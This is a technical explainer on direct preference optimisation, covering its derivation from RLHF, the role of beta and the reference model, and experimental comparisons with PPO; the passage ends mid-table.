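# Direct preference optimisation: how it works, and how it fares as a baseline for unlearning and other tasks

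## Training on preferences: the background

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons. Each training example contains a prompt and two answers, one marked as better, and the aim is to make the model favour answers like the better one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure behind ChatGPT, and tested it on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue. Researchers have since applied DPO to tasks well beyond these, and it has become a standard comparison method in unlearning, where the goal is to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data.

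DPO uses the same data, model of human choice and objective as RLHF, and differs only in how it optimises that objective. This section therefore first explains the probability of an answer, which both methods adjust, and then RLHF.

### The probability of an answer

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

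π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and y₁, y₂, y₃ are its tokens. The letter π stands for "policy", a word from reinforcement learning for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. In preference training, the policy is the language model being trained, and the action is an answer.

A model asked "What is the capital of France?" might give "It" a probability of 0.5 as the first token, then "is" 0.8, then "Paris" 0.9. The probability of the answer "It is Paris" is then 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36.

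Products like this shrink fast. An answer of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, which a computer using the ordinary 32-bit number format would round to zero. Researchers therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The three tokens above have natural logarithms of −0.69, −0.22 and −0.11, and their sum, −1.02, is the log-probability of the answer. The 200-token answer has a log-probability of about −139, which is easy to store. Logarithms also make relative changes easy to read, because doubling an answer's probability adds 0.69 to its log-probability, however likely the answer was to begin with.

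For a given prompt, the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. Training that lowers the probability of one answer must therefore raise the probability of others, but this constraint doesn't determine which ones.

### Supervised fine-tuning and preference pairs

After pretraining on huge amounts of web text, a language model mostly just continues whatever text it is given. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a model that follows "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?", because lists of questions are common on the web. Developers usually fix this with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They collect prompts with good answers and train the model to give those answers a higher log-probability, token by token. They typically leave the prompt's tokens out of the training loss, so the model learns to answer questions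 rather than write them.

SFT, however, treats every example as an answer to imitate and has no way to mark an answer as one to avoid. Good examples can also be hard to write. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2025) considers a user who asks how to break into a computer system. The right response depends on context and on ethical judgements that few people could spell out in full, but most people can still pick the better of two responses. The practical case for using comparisons, according to Rafailov and colleagues, is that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

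A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. In the standard procedure, the model produces both answers after SFT, and a person compares them. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a looser version, in which the answers may come from either a person or a language model. Some projects also record how strongly one answer is preferred. Lambert describes an eight-point scale from early work on chat models, running from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, but the developers reduced each rating to a simple choice between the two before training.

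Paid workers following long written instructions have done most of the labelling for the best-known commercial models, but language models now do much of it as well. UltraFeedback, a public dataset that did a lot to make DPO popular, consists of judgements by a model. Some pairs are made without anyone judging which answer is better. For a mathematics problem, a program can take a correct solution as the chosen answer and an incorrect one as the rejected answer. To teach a model to obey a constraint such as "start each sentence with the letter g", a developer can ask for the same poem with and without the constraint, then mark the version that obeys it as chosen. Such pairs record what the developer wanted the model to do rather than what a reader liked, but the training procedure treats both kinds of pair the same way.

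Human raters tend to favour long answers, certain kinds of formatting and answers that agree with the user's stated beliefs. Training on their labels passes these biases on to the model.

### The three stages of RLHF

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a 2022 model whose recipe ChatGPT closely followed, set the classic three-stage pattern. By Lambert's count, the developers started with SFT on roughly 10,000 examples, then fitted a reward model to comparisons of answers to 33,000 prompts. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts to train the SFT model towards answers with high rewards. Recipes in 2026 have many more stages, and much of the added computation goes into reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. DPO, however, derives from the three-stage recipe.

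A reward model is usually a language model with its last layer changed, so that it reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, the reward r(x, y). Nobody tells it what the number should be. The labels only establish which of two answers won, so there has to be a rule that connects rewards to wins. The common choice is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcomes of pairwise comparisons:

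P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If answer A has a reward of 3 and answer B a reward of 2, the difference is 1, and the formula gives A about a 73% chance of being preferred. Rewards of 103 and 102 give the same 73%. Only the difference matters, so adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves the probabilities unchanged, and the derivation of DPO depends on this property.

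To fit the reward model, developers minimise the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all the pairs. It behaves like this:

| Reward of chosen minus reward of rejected | Predicted chance that the chosen answer wins | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 2.13 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 |

Training changes the reward model a lot when it scores a pair in the wrong order, because the loss is large, but very little when the pair is already well separated in the right order.

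Bradley–Terry is a fairly strong assumption about people. If raters prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the formula implies that they prefer A to C 88% of the time. Real raters may not be this consistent. Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation that often works well, which seems about right.

With a reward model in hand, it would be natural to train the policy for the highest reward and stop there. RLHF adds a second term. Its objective is to maximise

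average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it was after SFT. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. To compute it here, one draws answers from the policy, takes the log-probability of each under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model, and averages. The difference for a single answer is its log-ratio. The divergence is zero when the two models agree exactly, and it grows as the policy puts its weight on answers that the reference model makes unlikely. The constant β (beta) sets the price of moving away.

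Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the KL term. First, the reward model was trained on the SFT model's answers, so its scores are reliable only for similar answers. Without the KL term, the policy would eventually produce strange text that scores highly but is no good. Second, the term preserves variety, since a policy trained only to maximise reward tends to collapse onto one high-scoring answer.

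The developer picks beta, which controls how far the same rewards move the best policy from the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives each of two answers half the time, and the better answer has a reward of 1 and the other 0. With beta at 1, a policy that always gives the better answer has an average reward of 1 and a divergence of 0.69, so its total (reward minus beta times divergence) is 0.31. A policy that gives the better answer 73% of the time has an average reward of only 0.73, but its divergence is 0.11 and its total is 0.62, the highest possible. With beta at 0.1, the best policy gives the better answer more than 99.99% of the time.

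The objective is hard to optimise with ordinary gradient training because answers are generated by sampling discrete tokens, and gradients can't pass back through the sampling step. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem, and the standard algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy generates answers to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. Another network, the value model, estimates what score to expect at each point in an answer. PPO then raises the probability of tokens that led to better results than expected and lowers the probability of tokens that led to worse ones. It also limits the size of each update by removing the benefit of moving a token's probability further in the same direction once it has left a narrow band around its earlier value. This limit applies to single steps, while the KL term restrains the policy's total distance from the reference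 model.

Xiao and Zhu count four models that this procedure needs (the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model), each about as complicated as a language model, and the policy has to keep generating new text throughout. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that several newer algorithms do without the value model. DPO removes the reward model and the reinforcement learning as well.

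### Offline and online training

Removing the reinforcement learning changes where the training answers come from. PPO is an online method, so the policy learns from answers it has just generated. If it develops a fault, the fault appears in the next batch and the reward model can give those answers a low score. DPO in its original form is an offline method. It trains on a fixed set of preference pairs collected in advance, and never samples from the policy during training.

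Offline training is cheaper and simpler, and it lets developers reuse public datasets. But a different model often wrote the answers in those datasets, and as the policy changes during training, the fixed answers become less like what it would generate. Liu and colleagues treat this mismatch as a significant limitation of offline DPO and survey many online versions, which generate and label new pairs during training. RLHF with PPO has a milder form of the same problem, because its reward model usually comes from a fixed set of comparisons too, and the model's scores become less reliable as the policy moves away from the answers in that set.

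Offline training directly controls the probabilities of the answers in the dataset, but it controls the probabilities of all other answers only indirectly. This matters for the cases ahead because the model may well produce an answer that isn't in the dataset.

### What a baseline is for

A baseline is an established method that researchers run alongside a new one for comparison. Suppose a team invents a way to make a model forget a book, and the model then answers 20% of questions about the book correctly. That result is hard to judge without knowing how existing methods perform on the same model and questions. DPO is a popular baseline because it is well known, takes little compute and is available in standard software.

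A baseline's score depends on the data and settings used in that run. The DPO paper came out in May 2023, but by Lambert's account no clearly influential model used the method until the autumn, when Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 appeared. He attributes the change to a lower learning rate, the setting that fixes how large a step each update takes. Lambert worked on both models, so this is an insider's recollection rather than a controlled experiment. If he is right, a team that ran DPO as a baseline in the summer of 2023 with the settings then in use would probably have wrongly concluded that the method was weak. He also suggests that students hold the loss fixed, change the dataset, and see whether the results move more than they do between one DPO-like loss and another. He expects that they usually will.

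Both problems get worse when researchers use DPO outside the setting it was designed for. A team with a new method has much more reason to tune that method than to tune the DPO baseline. Outside summaries and dialogue, there may also be no natural preference pairs. When the goal is to make a model forget a fact, the fact is the obvious rejected answer, but researchers have to make up the chosen one. It might be "I don't know", a false statement, or a polite refusal, and each of these trains a different model. A poor score for DPO in such a comparison could come from the method, the invented answers, or an untuned beta or learning rate.

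## How direct preference optimisation works

DPO starts from a formula that gives the best policy under the RLHF objective for any reward function. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula to give the reward in terms of the policy, then substituted the result into the Bradley–Terry model. The loss that normally trains a reward model then trains the language model itself.

### The best policy for a given reward

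Take a single prompt x and a fixed reward function r. The KL divergence is an average over the policy's own answers, so it can share an average with the reward. The aim is to find the policy π that maximises the average, over answers y drawn from π, of

r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

Dividing by −β turns this into a minimisation problem, in which the quantity to average is log(π / π_ref) − r/β. Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the two terms combine into one:

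log( π(y | x) / [ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) ] )

The average of this looks like a KL divergence between the policy and the expression in square brackets. But the bracket isn't a probability distribution, because its values over all possible answers don't add up to 1. Dividing by their sum fixes that. The sum, which physicists and statisticians call the partition function, is

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

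and the rescaled distribution is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). Z(x) depends only on the prompt, the reference model, the reward function and beta, so changing the policy does not affect it. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*.

The formula multiplies the reference probability of each answer by a factor that grows with the answer's reward, then rescales the products so they sum to 1. Suppose again that the reference model gives each of two answers half the time, that their rewards are 1 and 0, and that beta is 1. The factors are e (about 2.72) and 1, so the products are 1.36 and 0.5, and Z(x) is their sum, 1.86. Dividing by Z(x) gives probabilities of 73% and 27%, the policy that came out best in the earlier comparison.

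This result predates DPO. Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible answers of 20 tokens. Even estimating the sum takes a lot of computation, according to Rafailov and colleagues, which makes the formula hard to use directly.

### From the reward to a loss on the policy

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the best policy:

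r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

The first term, the log-ratio multiplied by beta, is the implicit reward. The second term, β log Z(x), still contains the troublesome sum, but it has the same value for every answer to the prompt. In the example, the implicit rewards of the two answers are 0.38 and −0.62, and the second term is 0.62. Adding 0.62 to each implicit reward gives the original rewards of 1 and 0.

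The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. When the formula above replaces each reward, β log Z(x) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( β log( π*(A | x) / π_ref(A | x) ) − β log( π*(B | x) / π_ref(B | x) ) )

Nobody knows π*, because nobody knows the raters' true reward function. But the same expression gives a predicted probability for each label under any candidate policy, so a developer can search for the policy that makes the observed labels most likely. This means replacing π* with the policy in training and minimising

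loss = −log σ(margin)

margin = β [ log π(chosen | x) − log π_ref(chosen | x) ] − β [ log π(rejected | x) − log π_ref(rejected | x) ]

averaged over all the preference pairs. The loss is the same logistic function that RLHF uses to fit a reward model, with the implicit reward in place of the reward model's output. It needs four log-probabilities per pair, all of them for answers already in the dataset. Since the policy doesn't have to generate anything, the obstacle that led RLHF to reinforcement learning disappears, and ordinary gradient training works.

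Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, describe DPO as classification, in which the policy and the reference model together predict which of two answers was preferred. The derivation also extends to longer rankings. If raters put four answers in order, the Plackett–Luce model, which generalises Bradley–Terry, gives the probability of the whole ordering, and Z(x) cancels there as well. The labels must still be comparisons, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* names as DPO's main drawback, since reinforcement learning can use any reward, including the result of a program that checks a single answer.

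### Which rewards a policy can express

Theorem 1 of the DPO paper shows that implicit rewards can express every preference that an ordinary reward model can. Rafailov and colleagues group together all reward functions whose difference depends only on the prompt. Reward functions in the same group predict the same preferences and have the same best policy, so it doesn't matter which one is used. The theorem is that every group contains a reward function of the form β log(π / π_ref), for some policy π.

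The proof reuses the derivation. Subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward function in the group gives another member of the group, because β log Z(x) depends only on the prompt. By the rearranged formula, the result equals the implicit reward of the best policy. In the example, rewards of 1 and 0 become 0.38 and −0.62, and so do rewards of 101 and 100. Each group has exactly one member of this form, because adding a constant to every log-ratio would stop the policy's probabilities from adding up to 1.

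The theorem assumes that beta is positive and that the reference model gives every answer a probability above zero. Language models meet the second condition in theory, since their last layer gives every token at least a tiny probability. The theorem also covers only preferences that some reward function can explain under Bradley–Terry or Plackett–Luce. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no reward function fits their preferences, and DPO can't handle this case any better than RLHF.

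Theorem 1 shows that a suitable policy exists, but not that a limited set of pairs can identify it or that gradient training will find it. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) caution in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that, although the non-zero condition keeps the implicit reward defined for answers the reference model makes very unlikely, the reward is poorly calibrated for those answers.

### The gradient

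Each training step moves the network's parameters against the gradient of the loss, which is the direction of steepest increase. For one pair, the gradient is

∇ loss = −β × σ(−margin) × [ ∇ log π(chosen | x) − ∇ log π(rejected | x) ]

where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. Because of the minus sign in front, a step against this gradient pushes the log-probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down.

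The weight σ(−margin) is the probability, under the implicit rewards, that the rejected answer wins. At the start of training the policy and the reference model are identical, so every margin is 0 and every weight is 0.5. A pair with a margin of −2, where the rejected answer has the higher implicit reward, has a weight of 0.88. At a margin of 4 the weight is 0.02, so the pair has almost no further influence.

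The reference model is frozen, so its log-probabilities contribute no gradient and affect training only by changing the weight. If the reference model already favours the chosen answer, the policy must favour it more strongly before the weight drops below 0.5. If the reference model favours the rejected answer, the policy has a positive margin as soon as it favours that answer less strongly. A low DPO loss therefore means that the policy has raised the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected answer's since the start of training, but it may still give the rejected answer more often.

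Rafailov and colleagues also tried training without the weight, using a method called unlikelihood training that raises the log-probability of chosen answers and lowers that of rejected ones. On the summarisation task, the resulting model started a sentence and then repeated the word "when" until it ran out of space. The researchers attribute this to the unlimited lowering of probabilities, which seems plausible, since the method pushes down a rejected answer's log-probability just as strongly when the answer is already very unlikely. But removing the weight also removes all influence of the reference model, so the experiment can't show whether a weight based on the policy alone would have been enough.

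Within a single step, the weight is a number that multiplies both pushes. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) uses this to split the update into two losses, one for learning from chosen answers and one for learning from rejected answers. The pushes can have unequal effects even though their weights are equal. Both act on the same parameters, so when the two answers have much in common, pushing down the rejected answer can also lower the probability of the chosen one, which researchers call likelihood displacement. Leaving the chosen answer out of the loss gives negative preference optimisation (NPO), an unlearning method.

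### Running the training

In outline, the procedure has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a model on good answers and make two copies of it. One copy stays frozen as the reference model, and the other is the policy.
2. Sample two answers to each prompt from the reference model, and have people mark the better one.
3. Compute the log-probabilities of both answers under both models. The reference model's values never change, so a single pass over the data before training can supply them.
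4. Compute the margins, loss and gradient for a batch of pairs, update the policy, and repeat with the next batch.

The loss takes only a few lines of code. By default, Rafailov and colleagues used a beta of 0.1, batches of 64 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which they raised gradually from zero over the first 150 steps. For summarisation, they changed beta to 0.5 and kept the other settings the same.

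Many developers skip the second step and use a public dataset, so they may not have the model that wrote its answers. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues recommend fine-tuning an available model on the chosen answers in the dataset and using the result as both the reference model and the starting policy. This makes the answers in the data more typical of the reference model, although it only approximates the model that wrote them.

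The choice of reference model matters because it sets the zero point for implicit rewards. Two teams can train on the same pairs with the same beta and still aim at different policies if one starts from a model that already gives the chosen answers and the other doesn't. Some later methods avoid this issue by dropping the reference model. SimPO (simple preference optimisation), one of the methods that Raheja and Pochhi survey, scores an answer by its average log-probability per token and requires the chosen answer to score higher than the rejected one by a fixed amount.

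### What beta does

In the RLHF objective, beta sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model, and in the DPO loss it multiplies log-ratios. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, points out that these two roles are connected, since the beta in the loss comes from the formula for the best policy.

The multiplier, beta, determines how far the policy must move to fit a given preference. Suppose raters choose one answer over another 88% of the time, a margin of 2. The gap between the two log-ratios must then be 2 divided by beta. With beta at 1, the gap is 2, and the odds between the two answers change by a factor of about 7 relative to the reference model. With beta at 0.5, the factor is about 55. With beta at 0.1, the gap is 20 and the factor is nearly 500 million. A small beta therefore lets the policy move far from the reference model,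 as it does in RLHF.

Beta also multiplies the gradient, but the usual optimisers mostly cancel the slowdown that a small beta would otherwise cause. RMSprop, which Rafailov and colleagues used, divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so scaling every gradient by the same factor makes little difference. A small beta mainly makes the weight take longer to fall, and the policy keeps moving for longer.

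The 88% example assumes that many people have judged the same pair. Preference datasets usually contain only one label per pair, so the chosen answer wins 100% of the time. The loss then keeps falling as the margin grows, and no finite margin brings it to zero. Conflicting labels on similar pairs limit the margins somewhat, as long as the network doesn't memorise each pair separately. Otherwise, beta affects only how quickly the push to widen the margin weakens as the margin grows, and the learning rate and length of the run determine where the policy ends up.

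*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) says this problem motivated identity preference optimisation (IPO), a variant of DPO. The claim behind IPO is that DPO overfits preferences that are certain or nearly certain, and in effect ignores the KL term. IPO replaces the logistic loss with a squared loss that has a finite target for the margin, so training pushes a pair's margin back down if it exceeds the target. Other researchers have kept the logistic loss and changed beta. For example, β-DPO, a method in the survey by Liu and colleagues, adjusts beta for each batch according to the differences in reward between chosen and rejected answers.

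A DPO baseline trained with the original beta of 0.1 may move much further from its reference model than the policies in the original experiments did if it is trained for ten times as many steps, or on pairs that are much easier to tell apart.

### Two policies with the same loss

IPO sets a finite target for the margin, but this does not determine the probabilities of the individual answers. In an example with a single pair and beta at 0.1, the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −40 and the rejected answer −38, so the rejected answer is about seven times as likely at the start of training. The table shows two policies that training might produce.

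| | Start | Chosen answer up, rejected down | Both answers down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of chosen answer | −40 | −38 | −45 |
| Log-probability of rejected answer | −38 | −43 | −50 |
| Log-ratio of chosen answer | 0 | 2 | −5 |
| Log-ratio of rejected answer | 0 | −5 | −12 |
| Margin | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.403 | 0.403 |
| Weight | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The middle column shows the result the labels seem intended to produce, with the chosen answer about seven times as likely as at the start. In the right-hand column, the chosen answer is about 150 times less likely than at the start. The loss and the weight are the same in both columns because they depend only on the difference between the two log-ratios, which is 7 in each case.

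A small drop in the probability of each token can make a whole answer about 150 times less likely. If the chosen answer has 50 tokens and each becomes about 10% less likely, the answer's log-probability falls by about 5, which corresponds to that factor of 150.

Asadi and colleagues attribute the problem to the loss setting only one condition on two unknown probabilities. They assume the label isn't fully certain, so the best margin is finite. In one of their examples, beta is 1, the reference probabilities are 0.02 for the chosen answer and 0.01 for the rejected one, and the target is a 91% chance that the chosen answer wins. The loss is then at its minimum whenever the chosen answer is 20 times as likely as the rejected one. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.02 meet this condition, and both are higher than in the reference model, but so do 0.004 and 0.0002, which are both lower. The two probabilities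 can't add up to more than 1, but they can fall towards zero at the same ratio without raising the loss.

The shape of the loss may also favour lowering the probability of the rejected answer over raising that of the chosen one. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues this from the logarithm, which is steeper at low probabilities. Cutting a probability from 0.50 to 0.49 lowers its logarithm by 0.02, while cutting one from 0.02 to 0.01 lowers it by 0.69. So once the rejected answer is less likely than the chosen one, taking a little probability from it widens the margin more than giving the same amount to the chosen answer. But training changes these probabilities only indirectly, through millions or billions of shared parameters, so the argument suggests a tendency and can't be used to predict what happens in a given run.

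Asadi and colleagues propose adding the missing condition. One version keeps the sum of the two log-probabilities the same as in the reference model. In the table above that sum is −78, so a policy with a margin of 0.7 would have to put the chosen answer at −36.5 and the rejected answer at −41.5. The chosen answer's log-probability then has to rise and the rejected answer's has to fall. In practice they add a penalty for breaking the condition, because enforcing it exactly is harder to compute. They report better results than ordinary DPO on a standard chat benchmark, using two preference datasets and models of up to 13 billion parameters. That supports the diagnosis, but the benchmark measures chat quality, and a penalty that improves chat may not help when the aim is to remove an answer.

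### No check on other answers

Neither column of the example shows what happens to the other answers the model could give. RLHF handles these with the KL term. PPO keeps sampling from the policy, so the penalty applies as soon as the policy starts to produce something the reference model would rarely write. DPO compares the two models only on the chosen and rejected answers in the dataset. Liu and colleagues call its KL constraint implicit, because the reference model appears in the loss but no term measures the divergence. Raheja and Pochhi say the constraint holds at the exact optimum but doesn't restrain the policy before it gets there. They see this as the reason DPO overfits more easily than PPO.

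An example with three possible answers shows the gap. The reference model gives A and B almost half the time each, and C once in a million. The data contain only A and B, with A preferred, and beta is 1. One policy gives A 73% of the time and B 27%. Another gives A 7.3%, B 2.7% and C the remaining 90%. A is 2.7 times as likely as B under both policies, so both have a margin of 1 and a loss of 0.31. The KL divergence from the reference model is about 0.1 for the first policy and about 12 for the second. RLHF would penalise the second policy heavily for this divergence, but the DPO loss is the same for both.

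Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove the extreme form of this result. If the reference model gives some answer a probability of exactly zero, a DPO policy can closely fit the true rewards on all the answers the reference model does produce and still have an infinite KL divergence from it. They also prove that if rewards lie between −R and R, the divergence of the best RLHF policy is at most 2R divided by beta. With rewards between −1 and 1 and beta at 1, the limit is 2, well below the 12 in the example. Real language models never give an answer a probability of exactly zero, so the divergence is not infinite in practice, but the example shows that it can still be large when the probability is tiny. Song and colleagues also note that the usual argument for DPO's equivalence with RLHF depends on the implicit reward being correct for every possible answer,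 which no finite dataset can ensure.

Shifting probability to answers outside the data can also improve a policy. Song and colleagues construct a small policy whose answers share features, so that training on some answers changes the probabilities of others predictably. Suppose three answers lie on a line, with quality improving from left to right, and each has a probability of one third. The data compare only the left and middle answers, and raters prefer the middle one. Training shifts probability to the right, perhaps to 9% for the left answer, 24% for the middle and 67% for the right. The chosen answer has become less likely, but the policy has improved because the best answer is now the most likely. This happens because the features happen to track quality. Song and colleagues show that when the answers share no such structure, DPO can just as easily raise the probability of a bad answer.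 Whether a real model resembles the helpful case depends on the task and the data, and cannot be determined from the loss alone.

Song and colleagues also measured the divergence in practice. They trained models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using either DPO or a hybrid that they call HyPO, which adds an explicit KL penalty computed on answers sampled from the policy during training. Averaged over three runs, the results were:

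| Model | Method | KL divergence from reference model | Win rate, judged by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 44.9 | 42.2% |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 27.1 | 46.4% |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 69.0 | 44.4% |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 49.0 | 50.5% |

The summaries had at most 53 tokens, so a divergence of 45 means that the DPO policy made each token in its summaries, on geometric average, more than twice as likely as the reference model did. The explicit penalty reduced the divergence by 40% for the smaller model and 29% for the larger one, and the summaries got better. A higher beta or a shorter run might also have kept DPO closer to its reference model, so the comparison applies to the settings that Song and colleagues chose. When they extended the larger model's training to five passes over the data, HyPO again stayed closer to the reference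 model than DPO.

The check can also be restored without sampling. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) rewrites the DPO loss so that the part restraining the policy is a separate term, and argues that the usual form of DPO oversimplifies this term. The complete term also covers answers outside the data, which is enough to determine the absolute probabilities that ordinary DPO leaves open. Computing it exactly would mean going through every possible answer, much like computing Z(x), so the method uses an approximation. With HyPO, the drawback is that the policy has to generate text throughout training, although the method still needs neither a reward model nor a value model.

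## Summaries and dialogue: the first experiments and the comparison with reinforcement learning

The DPO loss doesn't determine the probabilities of most answers, so the derivation alone isn't enough to tell how well the method trains a real model. In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues tested it on film reviews, Reddit summaries and dialogue, and reported that it did as well as PPO or better. Later researchers compared DPO with stronger versions of PPO and mostly found that PPO did better. The source of the training answers explains much of the disagreement.

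### Film reviews

The film-review experiment was the most controlled because the researchers knew the true reward, which came from a separate classifier that tells positive text from negative. They trained GPT-2-large, a 2019 model with 774 million parameters, to continue IMDb film reviews in a positive tone, given the first two to eight tokens. After SFT on reviews, the model wrote four continuations for each of 25,000 openings. The researchers then used the classifier's scores to pick the preferred continuation in each of the six possible pairs per opening, which gave them 150,000 preference pairs.

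The researchers made 22 training runs with DPO, PPO, unlikelihood training and SFT on the chosen answers, and varied how tightly each run held the policy to the reference model (DPO's beta ranged from 0.05 to 5). A policy can often get more reward just by moving further from the reference model, so after every 100 steps they recorded both the average reward and the KL divergence from that model. DPO achieved a higher reward than PPO at every level of divergence. This was true even when PPO received the classifier's own scores, so the gap arose because PPO optimised the shared objective less well, not because of errors in a learned reward model.

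The setting suited DPO well, though, because the reference model had written every answer in the data and a single classifier had labelled them all consistently. Each of these conditions is rare in real preference datasets.

### Reddit summaries

For summarisation, the researchers started with a version of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, that had undergone SFT on summaries of Reddit posts. They then trained it with DPO on existing human comparisons between pairs of summaries from a different but similarly trained model. GPT-4 judged the new summaries against human-written ones.

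The results depended on the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens. At temperature 0, where the model always takes the most probable token, DPO's summaries won about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%. Higher temperatures hurt PPO much more than DPO, and PPO's win rate could fall to that of the original GPT-J. SFT on the chosen summaries barely improved on the starting model, which suggests that DPO was also learning from the rejected summaries.

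GPT-4 is an imperfect judge, so the researchers also asked people to compare summaries with those of PPO at temperature 0, its best setting. They tried two GPT-4 prompts. The simple one asked which summary covered the important points better, and the other also asked for conciseness. The table shows how often each method beat PPO at temperature 0.

| Method | People | GPT-4, concise prompt | GPT-4, simple prompt |
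|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, temperature 0.25 | 58% | 54% | 47% |
| SFT, temperature 0.25 | 43% | 32% | 27% |
| PPO, temperature 1 | 17% | 12% | 13% |

With the simple prompt, GPT-4 puts PPO slightly ahead of DPO. Rafailov and colleagues used the concise prompt for their main results because its win rates were generally closer to people's. They noticed that with the simple prompt, GPT-4 preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. The human result is better evidence, but still limited. The comparison had 272 respondents, so the margin of error is about six percentage points, and two people judging the same pair agreed only 65% of the time.

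The researchers then tested both policies on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, with no further training. At temperature 0, DPO beat the summaries supplied with the articles 36% of the time and PPO 26%. DPO's lead was larger than on Reddit posts, even though PPO had also trained on extra unlabelled Reddit posts. DPO therefore performed better than PPO on news articles, but both policies lost most of their comparisons, so the test doesn't show that either was good at summarising news.

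### Dialogue without a working PPO model

The dialogue experiment used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which has 170,000 conversations that each end in a chosen and a rejected answer. The model that wrote the answers wasn't available, so the reference model was Pythia-2.8B, an open model, fine-tuned on the chosen answers. Of the methods that need little compute, only DPO produced answers that GPT-4 judged better than the dataset's chosen ones.

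The dialogue experiment had no proper PPO result for comparison. The researchers tried a publicly available PPO model trained on the same dataset, but found no prompt or temperature at which it did better than Pythia-2.8B without any preference training. As a stand-in for PPO, they used a method in which the SFT model writes 128 answers and a reward model picks the best. DPO matched or beat this method, which is a strong baseline but needs far too much computation for everyday use. Because the stand-in isn't PPO, the result shows that DPO works on real conversations but leaves open whether a competent PPO run would have done better.

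The models in these experiments had at most about 6 billion parameters. Late in training, DPO's win rate in dialogue dipped slightly, and the researchers asked whether this was an early sign of over-optimisation, a problem already known from RLHF.

### Stronger versions of PPO

By 2024, DPO models led many academic benchmarks, yet the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude had used PPO. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) suspected that academic versions of PPO were badly set up, and tested this on dialogue and programming problems.

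On programming, they were clearly right. After SFT, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 38.6% of the introductory problems in the APPS benchmark, with five attempts at each. Basic PPO with batches of 64 cut this to 18.0%, which on its own would suggest that PPO makes models worse at programming. Rescaling PPO's estimates of how much better than expected each answer was brought the score back to 38.1%, and larger batches raised it to 42.3%. Letting the reference model slowly follow the policy, instead of keeping it frozen, raised it to 44.4%.

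Tuning mattered much less in dialogue. Xu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on the Anthropic dataset and scored its answers with a reward model not used in training. Basic PPO scored 0.706 and fully tuned PPO 0.718, both well above DPO's 0.611. When GPT-4 compared DPO with tuned PPO, PPO won 42% of the comparisons, DPO won 30%, and the rest were ties. The 2023 experiment had found no usable PPO model on the same dataset. Given these later results, the PPO model it tried looks like an unlucky choice.

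### Answers from another model

Xu and colleagues also investigated why DPO fell behind. They used a safety dataset in which each answer is labelled safe or unsafe and each pair is labelled to show which answer is more helpful. The aim was to prefer the safer answer, or the more helpful one if both were safe. The starting model had been trained on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, so its answers were quite different from those in the safety data. In the table, helpfulness is a reward model's score relative to the model that the dataset's developers released.

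| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
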